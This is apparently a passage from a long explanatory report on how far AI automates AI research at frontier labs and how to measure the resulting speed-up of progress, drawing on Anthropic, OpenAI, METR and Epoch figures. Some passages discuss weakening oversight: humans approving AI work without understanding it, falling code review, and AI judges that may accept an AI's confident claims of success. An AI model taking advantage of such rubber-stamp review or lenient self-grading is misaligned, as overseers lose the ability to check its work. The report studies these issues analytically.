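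In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires efficiency returns and capability returns both to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.6 to 8.2, and efficiency returns of 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Both exceed 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations, but Tadepalli warns against treating that as the probability of an explosion, because the data are noisy and come from the past. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

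Progress could be fast even if *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if full automation cut the doubling time to one month and *r* were 0.7, software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year before slowing down. Nor does an *r* above 1 guarantee an enormous jump. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimates a 60% chance of an explosion that fits more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but only a 20% chance of one that fits in more than ten years' worth.

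### What could weaken the loop

The most serious doubt is whether experiments will limit the feedback loop. If researchers must test every idea on expensive computers, a million extra AI researchers may have to wait for the results. But the loop can continue on a fixed stock of chips if better thinking can replace some of the experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour from how companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can make up for a lack of compute. If it is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually stops progress from accelerating, unless research is so fruitful that progress would accelerate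 even with a fixed number of human researchers, which they find implausible.

Two ways of measuring compute gave opposite answers. Treating compute as a simple quantity gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means labour could easily replace it. Larger models may need larger tests, so the second estimate used the number of experiments a company could afford to run near the scale of the best models. This gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

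The data can't show which answer is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90% of research and development compute and final training runs used 10%. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but there is no evidence that it did.

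Eth and Davidson's main reply to the bottleneck is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. This helps if an experiment of a given size remains informative. But the same algorithms make the best models more powerful, and Whitfill and Wu point out that the number of experiments near that frontier doesn't increase. The feedback loop would then depend on learning from small experiments, which sometimes works. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

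Other evidence suggests that small experiments miss a lot. Josephson (2025), describing research by a University of Chicago team in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help large models most are roughly the ones that take the most compute to find and confirm. Cunningham and colleagues also accept that past algorithmic progress has favoured large models. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once training compute stopped growing. But they add that researchers may have found algorithms for large models because they expected to train large models, and might look for different ones if their stock of chips were fixed.

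A compute bottleneck could also allow very fast progress before it stopped the acceleration. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson uses a standard economic formula and assumes that compute and labour are fairly poor substitutes. Even under that assumption, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast.

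Today's agents seem to run out of ideas much sooner than human programmers do. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. This suggests that running more copies of the same AI adds little, although it doesn't show how much a better AI would add.

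A shortage of data is another possible limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress has really been progress in data. Some of those gains, such as those from filtering out poor web pages, can probably be made only once. Others may be easier to repeat, because AI could help design the tasks that companies use to train later models. There is evidence that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less likely. Data therefore looks like a less certain obstacle than compute for experiments.

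Companies could find out much more about these limits. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then comparing their progress. Using AI agents as the labour would make the trial cheaper. A company could spend even less by asking its research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

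### Narrow acceleration and temporary spurts

AI's ability to improve algorithms can accelerate on its own because the core loop needs no other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities used in this loop from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and their condition for acceleration includes only the narrow ones.

For broad capabilities to accelerate too, each gain in efficiency has to keep producing roughly as much broad ability as before. This could fail if practical work requires data that better algorithms can't supply. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, mainly in software, mathematics and other work where a computer can easily check the answer. It could then broaden, because an AI searching only for better benchmark scores could discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would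 help it with almost everything.

An acceleration may also be temporary, because some parts of the process have limited room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs a model on its chips is already 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. The total feedback could be above 1 for a few months and then fall below it.

A record of which parts of the process AI was improving would be more informative than a single measurement above 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains in work that is easy to verify, such as making models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures. The Epoch index might not show this difference because it is built from benchmarks, which also tend to favour tasks with easily checked answers.

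## Measuring how much of the research AI does

Measuring AI's current share of AI research requires a list of the tasks involved. Without one, people tend to judge by what is easiest to count, such as lines of code, and may overlook work that nobody has measured.

### An inventory of research work

Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database that divides about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Its closest match to an AI researcher has 15 tasks, and the first is so broad ("analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software") that it covers almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, proposes a list just for AI companies. It has more than sixty tasks in six categories:

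- **Decide** what to work on, what to continue and where to spend resources.
- **Design** research ideas and engineering specifications.
- **Build** code and datasets.
- **Run** training, tests, hardware and the service that users connect to.
- **Analyse** experiments, models and other people's work.
- **Communicate** findings, feedback and decisions.

Each category has smaller parts. "Run", for example, includes watching a training run for problems, keeping a large cluster of chips healthy, and keeping the public service reliable. Denain, Kwon and Ho split a task when AI might take over its parts at different times. They made finer divisions where a task needs research taste, because people disagree about how soon AI will have it. They did not sort tasks by stage of training, because writing code for experiments would then appear under every stage. The work of training a successor is therefore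 spread across several categories.

They rate AI's role in each task from 0 to 5. The table applies their definitions to an invented case in which a training run keeps crashing.

| Level | What AI does | The crashing run |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Not used | Nothing useful | An engineer finds and fixes the fault alone |
| 1: Marginal | Helps now and then with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text | The engineer asks AI what an error message means |
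| 2: Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person drives the work and reviews everything | AI writes a script to search the logs, and the engineer does the rest |
| 3: Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together | AI carries out each test that the engineer chooses |
| 4: Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | AI finds the cause and writes a repair, which the engineer approves |
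| 5: Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI notices the crash, repairs the fault and restarts the run |

AI does most of the task at level 4 and above, so the step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for the crossover. Averaging the levels can mislead because they are ranks, not quantities. For example, three tasks at level 4 and one at level 0 average 3, but the person doing the level 0 task could still delay the other three.

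Epoch AI admits that its ratings are quite subjective. The list also describes how people work today, and AIs may not need to do some of the tasks on it, such as writing memos to colleagues. If AI starts to make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, the list could omit them altogether.

### Anthropic's score on the scale

Anthropic applied the scale to itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI was involved. A separate copy of Claude then assigned the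 ratings.

By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, and none of the measured work was at level 5.

Whether AI does most of the work depends largely on how much of each level-3 task it does. Suppose AI does 80% of each task it leads, 50% of each level-3 task and 10% of the rest. With 26%, 64% and 10% of the work in those groups, AI would do 54% of the total. If it does only 30% of each level-3 task, which is also compatible with Anthropic's figures, the total falls to 41%.

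The share of tasks above a cut-off can jump when agents get slightly better at many tasks. A modest improvement could therefore have produced the whole rise from 1% to 26% in six months, if agents were already close to being able to lead a quarter of the work in February.

The boundary between levels 4 and 5 is also blurred. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that a person can supervise and approve a task, as "leads" requires, without understanding the result. It quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". If approval becomes a formality, a level 4 task is almost autonomous in practice.

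### Writing code and running experiments

The best-known figures are for code. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reported that as of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. The true share is probably higher, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's code and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. Anthropic's leaders have put the figure at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

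The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure its share of research progress, because coding is only one step in research and lines of code vary in value. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason, according to a post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that AI lets people produce a lot of very low-value code with little effort.

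Bodkin and colleagues report that AI also writes at least 75% of new code at OpenAI and Google. Google's figure covers the whole company, including software for search, maps and phones, so it is a poor measure of how much code AI writes at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory.

Anthropic tests experimental work more directly by giving each new model code that trains a small AI and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

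The comparison between models is fair because the task stayed the same, and it shows a very large improvement in one kind of work. The figure of 52 means little by itself because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. METR's NanoGPT test, in which agents soon ran out of easy improvements, is a better guide to what happens after that point.

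OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which the company published in November, gives success rates on the varied tasks that its researchers hand to agents. These are OpenAI's estimates, as summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Time a person would need | Completed without human help in March | In October |
|---|---|---|
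| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are percentages of the tasks that agents receive. If researchers hand over half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents complete only 23% of all such tasks alone. However, the figures leave out tasks that agents mostly completed but needed some help with. An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the previous six months.

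Success also varied widely with the type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of tasks in writing code to run models and serve them to users. The low rate on the coding tasks is a little surprising, because Cunningham and colleagues expected AI's early gains to be largest in work whose results a computer can check, such as making models run faster. Agents may still make large gains there if a few of their successes are valuable.

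### Designing experiments and choosing the next step

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was based on the stronger model's performance after learning from the weaker one. It measured how much of the gap this closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, designing every experiment themselves and sharing their findings with one another.

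The agents had much more time than the two researchers, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000 in compute. If the researchers each worked 40 hours, the agents worked ten times as long. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The experiment is good evidence that agents can design experiments when a clear score measures their progress, but much research has no such score.

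Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to ordinary research. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked them to propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

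The 64% figure doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher was known to have gone wrong. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. At those rates, a model would win more than half of all decisions only if researchers went wrong in at least 68% of them. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, since it shows that models improved on the same set of difficult decisions.

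### Choosing problems and training the successor

For its September report, OpenAI sorted the text that its coding agents produced into Epoch AI's categories. The amount of text in every category had grown since January, notably in technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning was still a very small share. Measuring by volume could understate AI's role in planning, because an agent needs only a few words to recommend a research direction but thousands of lines to pursue it. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. The company repeated in November that "humans are still central to AI development", as Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

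The best outside evidence on AI's role in training its successor is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on staff interviews and internal data. According to a summary by the website Globaia, AI mainly helps researchers and can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

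The combined evidence supports a rough rating for each stage at the leading companies in late 2026. The ranges are wide because the evidence comes from different companies and months.

| Stage | Approximate level | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | 1 to 2 | Set priorities and divide up compute |
| Designing experiments | 3, or 4 when the goal and score are fixed | Define the goal and decide what counts as success |
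| Writing code | 3 to 4 | Direct the work and review some of the results |
| Running and monitoring experiments | 4 | Deal with problems that agents can't solve |
| Interpreting results | 3 | Decide which results to trust and when to change course |
| Training the successor | 2 to 3 | Choose which changes go into the main run and approve it |

These ratings fall short of Bostrom's strict condition, that the system dominate in every significant dimension, if choosing problems counts as a dimension.

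### The dispute over research judgement

People are still better than AI at what researchers call taste: knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Favaro and Clark discuss the objection that taste is the most important part of research. If so, an AI that does everything else is a capable assistant but can't drive progress by itself. They agree that it's unclear whether today's training methods can produce good taste.

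One reason for doubt is that models have far fewer examples of research programmes to learn from than of coding problems. A model can practise coding on a huge number of problems because a test shows almost immediately whether the code works. A research programme may take a year to succeed or fail, and even a large company starts few of them. Taste also becomes more valuable as other work takes less effort. Anthropic's staff now produce many more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, and somebody has to choose among them.

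Favaro and Clark reply that AI research depends less on brilliant choices than people think. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the kind of work Claude does well. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* similarly treats much AI research as software engineering, including searching for optimisations and designing and testing training experiments.

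They also suggest that taste may be one more skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. The comparison is weak evidence, because language models could learn about jokes from huge amounts of text. The test on 129 moments is better evidence, because it shows AI's judgement about the next step in an investigation improving. Choosing what a team should investigate for the next year is harder, though, and the feedback is much slower.

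How much taste matters also depends on whether experiments mainly require engineers' time or compute. Suppose one in ten of an excellent researcher's ideas works, compared with one in a hundred of an AI's. The AI then needs ten times as many experiments for each success. If experiments mainly take engineers' time, cheap agents can run them all and the AI's poor taste hardly matters. If they mainly take compute, the AI needs about ten times as much of it, and good taste is very valuable. The dispute over judgement is therefore partly the same as the dispute over whether compute for experiments limits research, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't settle with their data.

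People could also keep making every important decision while AI greatly increased how much research each of them directs. Favaro and Clark argue that this alone would make progress compound. Whether progress compounds depends on the strength of the feedback as well as on how much of the work AI does.

### How the counts go wrong

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation, or 76% of the combined hours. But an agent can spend all night on an approach that a good researcher would drop after ten minutes. The figure shows how much work researchers hand to agents, but not how many researchers the agents replace, as Jungco notes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026).

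More output can also mean less checking. In leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code had risen while reviewers were writing fewer comments per line. They found that code from accounts that run fleets of agents received far fewer still. Some of this code may be good enough to need little discussion, but we can't tell it apart from unexamined code by counting lines.

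Researchers decide which tasks to give agents, so the agents' success rate depends on those choices as well as on their ability. The rate can rise even if the agents stay the same, because researchers learn which tasks agents do well and hand over more of those. If researchers instead give better agents harder tasks, the rate understates the improvement. OpenAI acknowledges that such changes may have affected its figures. A company could avoid the problem by giving agents a random sample of all its research tasks each quarter.

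Tasks with a clear outcome are also easier to include in an analysis. In its September analysis, OpenAI left out tasks where it couldn't tell whether the agent had succeeded. The excluded tasks probably contain a disproportionate share of vague, exploratory work, which may be where agents do worst.

**Counting new work.** In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's software by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic cites the fixes as work that wouldn't have happened without AI, so the fixes didn't save the company four years of labour.

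AI's share of tasks can greatly overstate its contribution if AI also does minor tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Suppose a team used to complete 100 tasks a month. AI takes over 40 of them and adds 60 minor ones. AI now does 100 of 160 tasks, or 63%, though it has taken over only 40% of the original work. If each new task is worth a tenth as much as an old one, AI supplies 43% of the total value.

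Another way to measure the agents' contribution, without counting tasks, is to ask what a team would give up to keep them. In a hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes, OpenAI's median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its compute. So the agents were worth a great deal to the team, but less than all of its people. These answers are guesses, because nobody had to make the choice.

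**Letting AI grade AI.** One copy of Claude rated Claude's role in Anthropic's work, and another judged Claude's next steps against the researchers'. Anthropic also used a Claude judge to estimate that Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. OpenAI used an agent to classify its own agents' successes. Companies use AI judges because people can't read millions of transcripts, but a judge may miss the same mistakes as the model it is judging. It may accept a confident claim of success, or prefer an answer because it resembles its own.

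The test on 127 strong human choices is a useful check for bias towards AI. The AI judge preferred the models' ideas in only about 20% of these cases, so it doesn't always favour AI, though a smaller bias could remain. This check applies only to the test of next steps. People could look for bias in the other figures by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the AI's verdicts.

Outsiders have few ways to run such checks. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, concluded that the existing evidence was insufficient for measuring automation, and much of it depends on what companies choose to release. METR later had unusually deep access to Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

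## Measuring how much AI speeds up progress

An AI can do much of a laboratory's work without making the laboratory much faster, so its share of the work doesn't show the speed-up factor. Calculating that factor requires knowing how fast the laboratory would progress with the same staff, chips and problems but no AI. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they have to use a substitute, such as the staff's own guesses, a group that works without AI, or the same company a few years earlier.

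The answer also depends on what is getting faster. AI might help an engineer finish a task sooner, a researcher produce more in a month, or a company find better algorithms sooner, or it might make each year's models improve by more. The gain usually shrinks from each of these to the next. In March 2026, Anthropic's research staff typically estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. In August, the company said its research wasn't yet moving twice as fast, which could be consistent with the staff's estimates because higher output per person doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same amount.

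### Asking the staff

For the March poll, Anthropic asked 130 people across its research teams to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would produce without any AI models. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the minor extra work that AI makes possible. The median answer was about four times as much output. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. It still finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

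The staff had to compare working with AI to working without it, which they no longer do. One employee said they hadn't written any code themselves in about five months. Someone in that position can only guess how a week without AI would go.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, had used a smaller survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised this use of the survey. Only 16 employees took part. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 40% had to give the same answer as those who put it at zero.

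Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this as a "no". METR had no evidence that Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone, but it warned that questioning only the people with worrying answers could bias the result, and so could telling staff at the start that the survey would help rule the threshold in or out.

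METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. It recommended larger surveys with neutral wording and finer-grained answers. It also suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on research, which don't depend on anyone's impressions.

Its most important criticism for the speed-up factor was that Anthropic had asked the wrong question. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, AI would not have replaced the researchers, but progress might still be far faster. Evidence that AI can't fully automate research therefore doesn't show that AI has little effect on the pace of progress.

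### Taking AI away

A randomised trial compares people who can use AI with people who can't, or the same people on tasks with and without AI. METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in early 2025. In it, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but the tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI.

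This is now a historical result about early-2025 tools. The participants mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were much weaker than the models Anthropic's staff had a year later. The participants' mistaken beliefs are still relevant, and METR cites its experience with such trials as a reason to distrust surveys about AI's effect on people's work.

The programmers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, when it had made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor in the March poll, their reported fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. There is no strong reason to expect exactly the same error from different people using much better tools, but the example shows that the real gain could be large even if the staff greatly overestimated it.

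METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers who had taken part in the original trial now needed 18% less time with AI, and new recruits needed 4% less, though both results were compatible with no effect. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the trial probably missed many of the tasks where AI helped most. Some also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long any one task took. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

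Trials like these become harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because people are less willing to work without it. They also measure individual tasks, while the speed-up factor concerns a whole laboratory. A company could withhold AI from entire teams for several months, but those teams would still benefit from code, tools and discoveries that AI had helped their colleagues produce. Suppose a team with AI makes 15 units of progress and a team without it makes 10, but 2 of those 10 depend on tools that AI built for other teams. The trial would measure a speed-up of 1.5, but without any AI the second team would have made only 8 units, so the full speed-up is almost 1.9.

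The trial could also overestimate how much AI helps. A team that suddenly lost AI might struggle for weeks with work it used to do easily, and so do worse than if the company had never had AI. A long trial would reduce this problem but cost the company more.

### Counting what people produce

Output per person is easier to measure than time saved, since companies already record code changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output using AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share of changes that the firm later reversed did not rise.

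The low rate of reversals is evidence that AI did not fill the codebase with obviously broken work. But the target of doubling output makes the result hard to interpret, because it gave developers a reason to split the same work into smaller changes, and some may have worked harder. A change can also be good enough to keep without adding much value.

Another 2026 study, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, compared coding activity with finished software. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but raised software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match either. If we take the largest gain in activity at face value, coding became 2.8 times as fast while software came out 1.3 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives the same 1.3-fold speedup if coding originally took about 36% of release time and the rest of the work took as long as before.

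The two studies are compatible because they measure different stages. A pull request is one step towards a product, which also depends on code review, testing, design and decisions about what to build. At Anthropic, for example, human code review became a bottleneck as staff produced more code, and the company now uses Claude to review every proposed change. It estimated that Claude's review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat website.

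Releases and downloads are better measures of what a software company achieves, but an AI laboratory needs a different final measure because it may release few models, and customers may choose a model for its price or marketing. The closest equivalent is how fast the laboratory's algorithms and models improve.

### Watching the pace of progress

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used such trends to judge whether AI had doubled the pace of its research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but did not believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. It was also less confident than before, because its most concrete tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between the best models.

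Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on its internal benchmarks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's Opus models followed the earlier trend and its Mythos models were several months ahead of it. Anthropic didn't believe that AI help had caused the jump to Mythos. This judgement matters because a jump caused by a new training method or a larger budget shouldn't count towards the speed-up factor.

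Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, updated the assessment. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, compared with 160.7 for Claude Opus 5 and 159.5 for Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had shifted the trend line up once without making it steeper, and that there was still no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI.

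Small changes in the slope would be hard to detect. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0. Mowshowitz treats 1.5 points as about a month of progress, and on that scale the interval covers about seven months. Errors that affect every model equally matter less when comparing them, but a few releases are still too few to measure a speed-up precisely.

The choice of measure matters too. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that the length of software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before, which is 1.75 times as fast. But across the three models it gives as examples, task length rose from four minutes to an hour and a half in one year, then to 12 hours in the next. That is about 4.5 doublings followed by 3, so these examples alone would suggest that progress was slowing. Whatever the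 true trend is, it can't show by itself how much of any acceleration came from AI.

Algorithmic efficiency is a useful measure because it excludes the direct effect of larger training budgets. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, but a seven-year average can't show whether AI doubled the pace in the last six months. Estimates for larger models and other stages of training range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The highest estimate implies almost six times as many doublings a year as the lowest, so comparing figures from two different methods could easily hide a real doubling of the pace or produce a false one.

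### A past trend is not a world without AI

A more basic problem with trends is that they compare today's pace with the past pace rather than with what today's pace would be without AI. The two baselines differ if research has become harder or if the company has hired more people and bought more chips.

The table gives two invented cases in which a laboratory used to make 10 units of progress a year.

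| | Pace now without AI | Pace now with AI | Increase over the past | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research has become harder | 7 | 14 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Staff and compute have grown | 15 | 20 | 2 | 1.33 |

In the first case, the trend rises by only 40% even though AI has doubled the pace, so a company that looked only at its trend would underestimate AI's effect. In the second, the pace has doubled mostly for other reasons, so the company would overestimate it.

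The first case may be partly true of Anthropic. In its September system card, the company says that AI use has been "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress". If so, progress would have slowed without AI, and the speed-up factor is greater than the trend suggests. Mowshowitz found it hard to reconcile the nearly straight trend with Anthropic's belief that AI was already making a large difference. He suggested that progress might be getting harder, but thought this was a stretch. It is more plausible than he allows, since economists have found rising research costs in many industries. However, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the effect is large enough to explain the trend.

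Anthropic removed many of its most useful indicators from the public Risk Report, and it admits that the indicators lag, so it would struggle to detect a very recent acceleration. As a partial outside check, METR tested Mythos 5.1 before release and found it much better than earlier public Claude models at speeding up the training of a small language model on a limited budget. It was still below expert level on the tests that required the most judgement and open-ended reasoning. METR tentatively concluded that these abilities alone weren't enough to fully automate AI research or drastically accelerate it.

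The disagreement continued after Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Mowshowitz (2026) titled the section on automated research in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2", using the company's name for this risk. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models helped its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". Like Claude's 800 error fixes, these migrations wouldn't have happened without AI, so they are hard to convert into a speed-up.

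### How four can become less than two

The March and August statements differ by more than a factor of two, and the August one covers a later period when Anthropic had stronger models. Staff overestimates could explain part of the gap. But even if every respondent was right, research as a whole could be less than twice as fast.

One reason is that some of the research process doesn't speed up. Suppose people do their part four times as fast, while training runs, long experiments and other waiting take the same time as before. By Amdahl's law, the whole process becomes twice as fast only if people's part used to take at least two-thirds of the time. If it took half, the process becomes 1.6 times as fast.

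Another reason is that extra research labour has diminishing returns when compute is limited. If each 1% increase in labour speeds up the discovery of better algorithms by 0.4%, then four times as much labour speeds it up by a factor of 4^0.4, or about 1.74. Four times as much labour would double the speed only if each 1% increase added at least 0.5%. These diminishing returns partly reflect some of the same bottlenecks, so we shouldn't apply both reductions in full.

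Models also improve because companies train them with more compute. If half of the usual progress comes from growth in compute that AI doesn't affect, speeding up the algorithmic half by a factor of 1.74 makes total progress only 1.37 times as fast. The table applies these steps to the staff's estimate, with and without a correction for an error like the one in METR's trial.

| What is getting faster | Taking the poll at face value | If staff overestimated by a factor of 1.5 |
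|---|---|---|
| Output per person | 4 | 2.7 |
| Discovery of better algorithms | 1.74 | 1.49 |
| Total progress in AI capability | 1.37 | 1.24 |

The 0.4 and the equal split are illustrative, but ordinary assumptions are enough to get from 4 to less than 2. The poll and the Risk Report are consistent, and it would be badly wrong to cite the poll as evidence that AI progress is four times as fast.

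### A doubling as a safety threshold

Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning sign. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July 8, a model meets the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that is probably related to the automation of AI research.

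For the second, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall AI capabilities at double the usual rate. It compares the pace with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest progress, sustained over at least three generations of models, that it saw before AI contributed significantly. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automated research rather than more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

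The February version of the policy described the threshold as compressing two years of progress from the 2018–2024 period into one. Some readers were unsure whether this referred to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity, so Anthropic (2026) revised the wording in April to specify capabilities. The July version adds that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress, so the fourfold estimate from the staff poll would not meet the threshold even if accurate.

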